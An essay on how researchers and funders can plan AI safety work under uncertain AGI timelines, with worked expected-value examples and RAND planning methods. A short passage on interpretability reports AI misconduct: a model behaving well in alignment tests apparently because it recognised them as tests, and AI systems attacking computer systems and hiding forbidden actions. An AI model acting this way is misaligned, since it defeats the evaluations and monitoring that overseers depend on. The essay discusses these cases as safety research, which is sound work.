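When AI systems begin to do safety research, people will want to direct them towards useful problems. Nesov argued that people can do this better if someone has already developed a line of research far enough to describe it clearly. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov was thinking especially of agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents reason and make decisions, which people might not make practical for decades without AI help. On this argument, half-finished theory has some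 value even if AI takes over research within a year or two.

This partly conflicts with Jurkovic's 2024 post, which advises doing only what must be done before AGI and leaving the rest to AGI. In Nesov's view, an early draft of a theory is one of the things to do before AGI, because people need it to tell the AI what to work on.

This works only if the AI is good enough to continue the research, is trustworthy enough for people to use what it produces, and has time to finish before a catastrophe. One commenter, Kajus, accepted the reasoning but pointed out that all of it depends on people being able to trust the future AI, and another, Haiku, thought they couldn't.

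Someone also has to set the AI to work on the problem. Replying to Nesov, Jurkovic thought this would usually be up to the leaders of AI companies, or to AI agents they had put in charge. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, the work on it will probably have been wasted. Researchers should therefore put more effort into earning credibility and agreeing on why their work matters.

John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company stays far ahead for long. As long as one company sells access to a nearly leading model, outside researchers can use it on their own problems without asking anyone, so Wentworth thought they should learn to work well with AI rather than try to persuade company leaders. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would still control the computing power and would spend more of it on their own research once AI could do that research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies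 might stop selling their best models, and that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lead could become an enormous gap in ability.

Wentworth's advice works only if access continues, and Jurkovic's only if the leaders can be persuaded. A researcher who doesn't know which to expect could write up the work so that either a company or an outsider can use it.

In another reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël warned that the unfinished work could do harm if the theory is flawed, because it could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research. Working on theory also leaves less time for testing current systems or working on policy. Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and suspected that researchers like the argument partly because it lets them continue what they were already doing.

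The figure of ten is a guess, but it is easy to get close to. The AI must be capable and trustworthy in time, someone must then direct it to the problem, the human work must point in the right direction, and that work must save the AI more than a trivial amount of effort. If each of these has a 60% chance, the chance that all four hold is 13%. Nesov's argument shows that a short timeline doesn't reduce the value of long-term research to zero, which is weaker than the claim in the title. At 13%, a theory that would have been 20 times as valuable as the manager's test could still be the better investment, but not one that would have been only five times as valuable.

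Anyone who does start such work should organise it so that it can be handed over. One commenter noted that the most useful things to leave behind are a way to check whether an approach works and evidence about whether it could ever work. Instead of a final report in 2029, the manager could ask a theorist to deliver a clear statement of the problem, the failed attempts and some tests for a solution by March 2028. Jurkovic also suggested postponing the parts that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

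Data about slow processes is different, as avturchin pointed out in the same discussion. An AI might do years of thinking in a week, but it can't go back and measure how the same people aged over the past decade. The manager should therefore be slower to postpone a study that requires waiting than one that is mostly analysis.

### Two teams that shortened their horizons

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have teams working on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Both teams used to aim for something close to a complete explanation, but have moved towards work with more immediate uses. The reason may not be that they expect AGI soon.

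Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published in December 2025, gives disappointing progress as one of the main reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. They had judged progress largely by how accurately the tool reconstructed that activity, without knowing how accurate it needed to be. When researchers tried the tool on practical tasks, it often did worse than simpler methods. The team now wants to judge each project by its results on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones.

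Its leading example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to reduce this detection, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model to fix the test.

The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and says AGI timelines are only part of the reason. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would expect research with frequent feedback to progress faster. It also thinks AGI in two to five years is likely enough to make work that would help by then particularly valuable. In its view, either point alone supports some of the new approach. A reader who is confident that AGI is decades away could therefore reject the urgency and still adopt the proxy tasks.

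A year later, on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team was making its own change, focusing more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are problems that already exist. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

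These reasons would be just as good if AGI were 20 years away, because Lindsey starts from incidents that have already happened and models that people already use. The team's new horizon of 6 to 18 months is therefore not a sign that Anthropic expects AGI within 18 months. Jurkovic derived a similar window, 6 to 12 months, from a forecast, so the case for it would weaken if the forecast moved to 2040.

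A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that asking for a payoff within ten years discourages the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have worked on something else. The objection applies to working backwards in general, because a planner can't list a discovery nobody has thought of yet among the things that must be true by a certain date.

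Google DeepMind accepts that this might be right, and its researchers disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They think some of the field should do it, but expect that the field already does too much because researchers enjoy it. They recommend exploring freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a practical test of any findings. After that, researchers should continue only if they make a deliberate choice to do so.

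Google DeepMind's own post includes a case that supports the objector. One of Lindsey's projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. That eventually led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if the researchers had begun with a proxy task, but adds that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

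Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 23 years after returning from the voyage of the *Beagle*, so his example would matter less if AGI really were 18 months away. The objection is stronger against a whole field that plans on that date, because if AGI takes another 20 years, the field will have spent those years on questions it could answer in a few weeks.

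## Weighing the scenario by its likelihood and by what can be done in it

The fund manager now knows what she would fund if AGI were coming in June 2028, but it probably isn't. Before she spends any money, she has to compare that plan with plans for other dates. For each date, she needs to know how likely it is and how much good her effort would do if AGI came then. People who plan around AI call the second quantity leverage. She multiplies the two for each date and adds up the results, which is the same expected-value calculation as before with more cases.

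An unlikely date can matter as much as a likely one. If a grant would do 20 units of good in a scenario with a 10% chance, that scenario adds 2 units to the grant's expected good. A scenario with a 50% chance, where the grant would do 4 units of good, adds the same amount. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord attributes some disagreements about timelines to this difference between likelihood and importance. He says people who talk about AGI in a few years often mean that it would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening, while people who talk about 10 to 20 years mean that a later date is more likely, and he agrees with both claims.

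### How leverage changes with the date

People often argue that early AGI offers the most leverage, because few people are preparing for it and because it brings a higher risk of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from humanity. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill think this leaves out too much. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, they compared three dates for the full automation of AI research and development (R&D), and deliberately set aside how likely each date was:

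| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a different company or a government project, but China has a substantial chance | The US and China are about equally likely |
| The world at the time | Much like today's, with no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI | Governments and companies have had years to get used to AI | AI has long been part of the economy |
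| Progress afterwards | Very fast | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| People working on AI safety | They have plenty of money but can't spend most of it well in time | They have had eight more years to grow | They understand the problem much better, but may lack good things to fund |

Someone can improve the long-term future by making a takeover less likely, or by making the future better if there is no takeover. Preventing a coup that relies on AI would be an example of the second kind of work. The two kinds need different calculations:

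- Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover
- Trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

The usual argument for early dates covers only the reduction in takeover risk. But preventing a takeover does less good if the world is likely to go badly for another reason, such as a dictatorship. To see how much this matters, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that the future goes about as well as it could if there is no takeover. They broke it into four conditions, and estimated each one assuming that the conditions above it hold:

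| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
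| They don't fail badly at reflecting on their values or at cooperating | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Multiplier for the value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's multipliers are three to five times as large as MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. This makes little difference to the choice of date, which depends only on the ratios between the columns. Both think the future looks best if automation comes in 2035.

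Dividing 0.27 by 0.21 gives 1.29. If the dates were equally likely, someone using Taylor's figures should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, they would need to reduce it by 54% more. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need a reduction 93% larger on Taylor's figures or 58% larger on MacAskill's. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so the 93% should be about 75%, but this doesn't change the order of the dates.

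Taylor's reasoning about power explains why 2035 is the best of the three dates. If automation comes in 2027, the US will probably gain a decisive advantage over every other country, and Taylor gives a 22% chance that a small group then seizes power there. If it comes in 2045, that chance falls to 7%, but China's chance of gaining the decisive advantage rises to 50%, from 10% in 2027, and Taylor thinks a Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If it comes in 2035, both risks are moderate.

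However, little of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the first row. Most of it comes from the rows on values and reflection, whose numbers Taylor calls "illegible guesses". With the 2035 figures in those two rows, the 2027 multiplier would have been 0.26 and the threshold would have fallen from 29% to about 4%.

Forethought gives different advice to people with different resources. Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start now should probably focus on short timelines, because skilled people will be scarce and their work could reduce the risk by enough to pass the threshold. Funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. If progress is slower later on, funders might also be able to pay for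 large numbers of AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers but still under human control.

More time would also give funders more to spend. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for eight years, its resources would be two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would have had longer to notice the problem, so each dollar might accomplish less.

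Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, plan for AGI arriving around 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI comes later, so an improvement is more likely to matter. They couldn't tell whether improvements would be easier or harder to make by then. People would understand more, but those now worried about AI safety would probably have less influence over whoever was building AGI.

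The two authors warn against relying on their numbers. Before the exercise, they expected later dates to lead to better futures. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think it matters more that planners include the value of the future at all. This is sensible, so nobody should choose a career because of a 29% threshold.

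### One budget and three dates

The note's thresholds apply only if the dates are equally likely. Otherwise, a planner has to multiply the threshold by the likelihood of the later date relative to the earlier one. If automation around 2035 is twice as likely as automation by 2027, Taylor's 1.29 becomes 2.58, so effort aimed at the early date would need to reduce takeover risk by more than two and a half times as much as effort aimed at the later date. If automation around 2035 is only half as likely, the threshold falls to about 0.65, and effort aimed at the early date could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by less.

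The manager can work this through for two grants that would each reduce takeover risk. One is an emergency project that tests safety methods inside AI companies over the next few months. The other pays for doctorates in AI safety. She divides the future into three periods and uses Taylor's multiplier for the scenario closest to each, with 0.16 for the last. She gives AI R&D a 25% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, the same as her credence in AGI by then. The scores for risk reduction are her own guesses:

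| | By the end of 2028 | 2029–2039 | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Risk reduction from the emergency project | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk reduction from the doctorates | 0 | 5 | 3 |

For each grant, she multiplies the probability, the value and the risk reduction in each column, and adds the results:

- Emergency project: 0.25 × 0.21 × 8 + 0.45 × 0.27 × 2 + 0.30 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.71
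- Doctorates: 0 + 0.45 × 0.27 × 5 + 0.30 × 0.16 × 3 = 0.75

The doctorates come out slightly ahead. If she had assumed the early date, she would have compared 8 with 0 and never considered the doctorates. If she had left out the value of the future, the emergency project would have come out ahead, 3.20 to 3.15.

Because the result is so close, she should check how far her 25% would have to move to change it. Suppose she keeps the remaining probability split three to two between the later periods. With Taylor's multipliers, the emergency project is the better choice once the chance of early automation passes 27%. With MacAskill's the threshold is 31%, and if she treats every future as equally valuable it is 24.5%. Adjusting for the value of the future therefore moves the threshold by only a few percentage points.

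Published forecasts differ by far more than that. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). At 60%, the emergency project scores 1.16 and the doctorates score 0.40.

### The case against planning on one year

Ord advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that most of them are wrong. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because any of them might easily be the one who sees things more clearly. Most forecasters also give wide ranges. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological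 progress. The median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, and even the most likely term had only a 35% chance. Someone who prepared for that term alone would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

They would also have prepared for only one kind of world. By 2035 the leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have turned voters against AI. People who had warned that AI would transform the world by 2028 might have lost credibility. Ord therefore suggests being less willing to say things that would look foolish if AI takes longer, and more open to ideas that couldn't work in today's politics.

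Long projects lose less value than people tend to think. Ord had thought there wasn't time to write another book, since it takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect. But Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If the book is worthless if transformative AI arrives first and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had if AI were no concern.

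The manager can use this calculation for any slow project, as long as she also compares the project with the alternatives. Suppose the book would do twice as much good as the best short project. After the reduction, it would still do 1.6 times as much good, so it is the better choice. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 50%, the two would be equally good. Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. If this neglect doubled the value of the short project, the short project would be the better choice even at Ord's odds.

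Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes 5 to 10 years should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and which now has more than 10,000 members. Another is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and most new organisations and fields never grow like that.

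Much of this advice is for communities rather than individuals. If thousands of people choose the option with the highest score, they will crowd into the same work and each will add less. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early AI. He also thinks specialists in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun betting on it.

### Whether the work still helps if the date is wrong

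Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points in a comment on the essay but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. This was partly because Greenblatt gave the full automation of AI R&D about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt also thought that people have more leverage if AI comes early, because fewer people are working on that case, the world will have changed less, and the risk is higher. Planning for something close may also help people think more concretely.

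Greenblatt's most useful argument is that work aimed at short timelines will probably remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and will usually do little harm, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. In the manager's table, this argument concerns the emergency project's 2 and 1 in the later periods and the doctorates' 0 in the early one.

Those entries make a large difference. With the original scores, she should switch to the emergency project at 27%. If the project were useless after 2028, she should wait until 37%, and if its later scores were 4 and 2, she should switch at 12%. This range is much wider than the one between Taylor's multipliers and MacAskill's, so an hour spent estimating how well the work transfers would help her more than an hour spent estimating the long-term value of the future.

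The claim is most plausible for people and skills. As Forethought also notes, researchers who work on an urgent problem form a community that can move on to something else if AI takes longer. It is less plausible for money, since a fund that spends its reserves in 2027 won't have them in 2035. Results can also lose value, because a detailed study of one model may interest nobody once its developer replaces it.

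Some urgent work could even do harm. One commenter doubted that the downside is small, and pointed to AI companies that say AGI may come soon, conclude that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then advance the frontier. If the emergency project might speed up AI development, the manager should consider giving it negative scores in the later columns.

Another commenter argued more simply for starting with the early date, because the work can only be done now if AI comes soon, and there will be time to do the rest if it comes late. This argument fails when later work depends on an early start. Students who begin doctorates in 2027 can supervise others in 2032, and if the fund waits until then, it can't make up the five years by spending more. Forethought makes the same point about building up an AI safety community in China and supporting junior politicians, who need time to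 reach higher office.

The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously is that many people should be trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. Greenblatt's disagreement with Taylor and MacAskill is therefore smaller than it looks. All three would tell an experienced safety researcher to focus on scenarios where AI comes early, and they differ mainly about what everyone else should do.

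### Other reasons to favour early or late dates

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, which followed Ord's essay in 2026, collects the main arguments on each side. Besides the ones that depend on how likely disaster is, Delaney gives three reasons to act on early dates:

- **Neglectedness.** If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had a chance to work on safety, so each one contributes more.
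- **Predictability.** People can guess fairly well how AGI would be built in the next few years and who would build it. It is harder to know what to do now about a new kind of AI in 2040.
- **Option value.** Someone who prepares for an early date and turns out to be wrong has time to make a new plan. Someone who prepares for a late date and turns out to be wrong does not.

The reasons to act on later dates are partly about the planner:

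- **Career growth.** Many people in AI safety are young, and will be more senior and more influential in ten years.
- **Work in sequence.** Some things take many steps, such as an international agreement, or grow slowly at first, such as a movement. Extra money at the end can't replace the missing years.
- **Politics.** Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may do better to plan for a later government.
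- **Better futures.** The best outcomes may need a long time to prepare, although China or another autocracy may then be more likely to lead.

Several of these arguments apply to some people much more than others. Predictability should matter a lot to someone drafting rules for a particular company, but very little to someone teaching mathematics to future researchers. Option value depends on how easily a person can change direction, and someone who gave up a degree to work on an urgent project may find it hard to go back. The argument from neglectedness weakens as more people act on it.

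Delaney finds the reasons for early dates a little stronger and tentatively suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived. This date falls in 2029 on the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord used, and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's own. The rule is easy to remember and favours early dates without going to the extreme, but it reduces a whole distribution to one year, and Delaney accepts that it is very simplistic.

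Two people with the same forecast can also be right to plan for different AGI dates. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government roles should concentrate on very early dates, and school pupils on later ones. Internal policy at an AI company could matter within months, while work on Chinese domestic policy, or in countries other than the two AI superpowers, is more useful if AGI is further off. US government policy matters on almost any timeline.

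One reader wanted something more practical and suggested a grid with specific projects as rows, periods as columns, and a high, medium or low rating for leverage in each cell. The manager's table is a small version of this. Even with rough ratings, she could see which projects rate well in every period, and she could fund those without first deciding when she expects AGI.

### What the forecasts of 2026 changed

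Forethought published its note in January and Ord's essay appeared in March. Since then, several of the forecasters involved have moved to earlier dates:

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: chance that AI fully automates AI R&D by the end of 2028 | About 15% | About 26% (April) |
| Kokotajlo: median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April) |
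| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 | Between 10% and 27% (Kokotajlo, March) | 35–65% (Kokotajlo and colleagues, November) |

Greenblatt explained the first change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). With fairly simple supporting software, AI systems had completed programming projects that would take a person months, when they could easily check their own work. The second change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

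The November figures from Lifland and colleagues are the most dramatic. The group also expects AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI much, so a planner who expects a slowdown should use lower figures. Under the same assumption, Kokotajlo's probability for the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, must now be at least 35%, up from 28%.

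The new forecasts rely heavily on one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain, and METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

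In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's findings to point out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Forecasts can also move the other way. A year earlier, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had roughly halved his estimate of the chance of full automation within three years. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, they found that an acceleration as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. This is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously and to treat the latest figure as provisional.

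Ord's general argument holds even for a forecaster who gives a 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028, because the remaining 35% for later dates is too much to ignore. But the estimate that a five-year book keeps 80% of its value depends on Ord's own odds. A planner who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years should expect the book to keep only 40% of its value, so it would have to be two and a half times as good as the best short project to match it in expected value.

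Taylor and MacAskill's main point also still holds, since it doesn't depend on any forecast, but their advice to funders is weaker. If we use Clark's probabilities of 60% for the early period and 24% for the middle one, Taylor's threshold falls from 1.29 to about 0.5. Grants aimed at the early date could then be better even if they reduced takeover risk by only a little over half as much as later grants would. This helps only if funders can find something useful to pay for in time, and the difficulty of doing so was Taylor and MacAskill's original reason for advising them to focus on 2035. Greenblatt's advice to most people looks stronger than it did in March.

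The 2025 essay *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in timelines don't matter to someone with a strong intervention, and that a project whose value depends on every small change is probably too fragile to work on. The manager's table shows when this is right. If the emergency project scored 30 in the early period instead of 8, she should fund it at any chance above 9%, and Greenblatt's move from 15% to 26% would not change her decision. With the actual scores, she should switch at 27%, so a small rise from 26% would change it.

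Large changes in the AGI forecast matter even for strong projects that take decades. An advocate of reprogenetics reports that several funders have refused to support it on the grounds that AGI is coming too soon. If the chance of AGI arriving in the next 20 years is 40% rather than 90%, the chance that such work will be in time is 60% rather than 10%. Lifland observed in the discussion of the August update that a one-year difference between forecasts matters more when both dates are near.

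The passing months have changed leverage as well as probability. When Taylor and MacAskill wrote their note, people had 23 months to act before the end of 2027, and as of December 2026 they have 13. That time may be shorter still, because the most important decisions could come before the technology does. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) therefore proposes dating timelines by when people will make those decisions rather than by what AI can do.

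If a late start meant that the emergency project could reduce takeover risk by 4 instead of 8, the manager should choose it only if the chance of early automation was at least 42%. At Clark's 60% she should still fund it. At 35% she should now fund the doctorates, though the project was the better choice with the reduction of 8.

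## Protecting the plan in case the assumption is false

Suppose the fund's trustees read the November forecasts and decide to plan on AGI arriving by December 2028. They will stop offering doctorates, spend the fund's $1 million reserve on short projects, and end the agreement with the university that trains the students. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the fund will begin 2029 with no reserve, no students and no university partner. The manager still thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2028. She can't overrule the trustees, but she can limit the damage if they are wrong.

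The US Army had a similar problem around 1990. Its long-range planners had extrapolated current trends to a single most likely future, which was reasonable during the Cold War but much less so after the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND, a research institute that advises the Army, developed a method that starts from the assumptions behind a plan instead. The method has five steps (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993): find the assumptions, pick out the ones most likely to cause trouble, choose signposts, take shaping actions and take hedging actions. It tests an existing plan, so the manager can use it on the trustees' plan without first persuading them to write a new one.

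### Finding the assumptions that matter

Here, an assumption is any claim about the future that underlies a plan, including claims everyone regards as facts. Planners state some of these and never notice others. When Dewar and colleagues examined a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that the US would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

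They looked for unstated assumptions by picking out choices in the plan and asking what would have to be true for each choice to be right. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more than a promise to produce the best possible soldiers, because no army would choose the opposite of that promise. Similarly, the manager learns nothing from the trustees' promise to fund excellent research. Their decision to spend the whole reserve by the end of 2028 is more useful, because it makes sense only if the fund won't need money in 2029 or can easily raise more.

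The trustees created that assumption themselves. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a company that responds to a cheaper rival by installing novel machinery. The company now depends on the machinery arriving on time, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years, though neither mattered before. Likewise, the fund didn't depend on its donors giving in 2029 until the trustees decided to spend its savings. Dewar recommends showing the finished list of assumptions to an outsider and saying that it has everything the planners could think of, because people enjoy pointing out an obvious omission.

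An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the planning period would make it false. The period matters because any assumption could fail eventually. For the trustees, it ends in December 2028:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable by December 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by then | Yes | Yes |
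| AI companies let the fund's grantees test their systems | Yes | Yes |
| Donors will give again in 2029 | Yes | Yes |
| The law lets the fund spend its reserve | Yes | Hardly |
| The fund keeps its present office | No | Yes |

The manager can ignore the last two rows, but she should be careful about what she calls invulnerable. Dewar and colleagues recall that Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but decided it was a curiosity with little to do with their trade.

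### Signposts, shaping actions and hedges

Dewar explains the remaining steps with a dinner date that relies on an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge, because it helps only if the assumption fails. A signpost is an event that signals trouble early enough to act, such as a rain forecast on the morning of a patio dinner.

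The manager needs signposts because the trustees won't know for certain that AGI is late until January 2029, when the money is gone. She fills in a row for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by December 2028 | By September 2027, no AI system has completed a project from the fund's own list for less than the grant | None | Keep two doctoral places open at the university |
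| Companies give grantees access | Two companies refuse access within six months | Get written agreements before awarding grants | Design tests that also run on models anyone can download |
| Donors will give again in 2029 | By mid-2027, fewer than half the regular donors have renewed | Tell donors now that the date may be wrong | Keep a year's running costs |

She chooses September 2027 because the university needs a year's notice to recruit students for autumn 2028. A later signpost might be more reliable, but the fund couldn't act on it in time. If the September 2027 signpost is missed, that wouldn't prove that AGI will be late, since AI might improve very quickly in 2028, so the trustees should reconsider the plan rather than automatically reverse it.

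The cell for shaping actions on the AGI date is deliberately empty, because such an action would normally mean helping AGI arrive on schedule, and nobody should do that to protect a grant budget. Dewar and colleagues define shaping actions as ones that either prevent or cause the failure of an assumption, so planners must first decide whether they want the assumption to hold. A government that plans on AGI within two years, but would prefer a later date, can prepare for AGI by then while also negotiating a slowdown that would make the assumption false.

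To find hedges, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and planning again from there. They note that this treats a failure that is only plausible as if it were certain. The manager would plan as she did on the first afternoon, but from the opposite premise. She would suppose that it is January 2029 and AGI hasn't arrived, and ask what she wishes the fund had done in 2026.

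She would probably wish it had kept the university. Suppose two doctoral places would cost $40,000 more than they are worth to the short-term plan, and rebuilding the scheme after 2028 would cost $200,000. The places are then worth funding if the chance of needing the scheme again is above 20%. A trustee who is 75% sure that AGI will arrive in time should still pay for them, because that leaves a 25% chance that it won't.

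There is little firm evidence that the method works. Dewar says a typical exercise uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, one exercise found that a manufacturer was assuming the economy would keep booming. The market fell before the company had finished considering a downturn, so it was less surprised but not fully prepared. These accounts come from Dewar, who developed the method, and nobody can count the surprises a planner avoided. But a small organisation can complete the exercise in a day or two, so preventing even a few mistakes would make it worthwhile.

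### Choosing a plan that does acceptably in every case

Assumption-based planning keeps the trustees' plan and adds protection. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, compares plans across many possible futures, often thousands in a computer model, to find one that does acceptably in most. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using it to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

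The manager's original table was a tiny version, with three programmes and two futures. One way to judge each programme is by how far it falls short of the best choice in each future:

| Option | Shortfall if AGI arrives within two years | Shortfall if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Short project | 0 | 10 |
| Long project | 9 | 0 |
| Mixed programme | 3 | 4 |

The mixed programme is the most robust, because it is never more than 4 points below the best option. At the manager's credence of 25%, its expected value is 7.75, which is 1.5 points lower than the long project's 9.25. Accepting that lower average may be worthwhile if a bad result would close the fund. It probably isn't for a large foundation with hundreds of grants, since good results in some will balance bad results in others.

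People who use the method usually start by finding the conditions in which a plan fails, and only then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan. The manager's long project fails if AGI comes early, and she has already worked out that the threshold for changing plans is a 40% chance of that happening.

The result depends on which futures the manager includes and how large a shortfall she accepts. If she insisted on a shortfall of no more than 2 in either case, no programme would pass. If she added a future in which AI companies shut out all outside researchers, the mixed programme might fail there too.

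The two RAND methods are compatible. Lempert and Dewar both worked on *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues), which uses assumption-based planning to find the weak points in rival strategies. The manager could likewise look for a robust programme first, then list the assumptions it still depends on.

### Commitments that are hard to take back

One purpose of a hedge, according to Dewar and colleagues, is to preserve important options. Before acting on an assumed date, a planner should therefore ask what it would cost to undo each step:

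| Commitment | What it takes to undo | A version that is easier to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Spending savings | Years of saving again, and the lost returns | Spend a fixed share and keep a year's living costs |
| Abandoning a degree or training | A new application, and perhaps starting again | Take a leave of absence with a return date |
| Breaking with allies | Their forgiveness, which nobody can buy or schedule | Disagree about the date but keep the shared projects |
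| Publicly predicting AGI in a particular year | A correction that fewer people will see | Publish a probability, a definition and a date for revising it |

Savings are harder to replace than they look because the lost returns add up. A 35-year-old who invests $50,000 at 5% a year after inflation will have about $216,000 at 65. Even with a 25% chance that AGI will make the money worthless to them, its expected value is about $162,000, so they should want something quite valuable in exchange for spending the $50,000 now.

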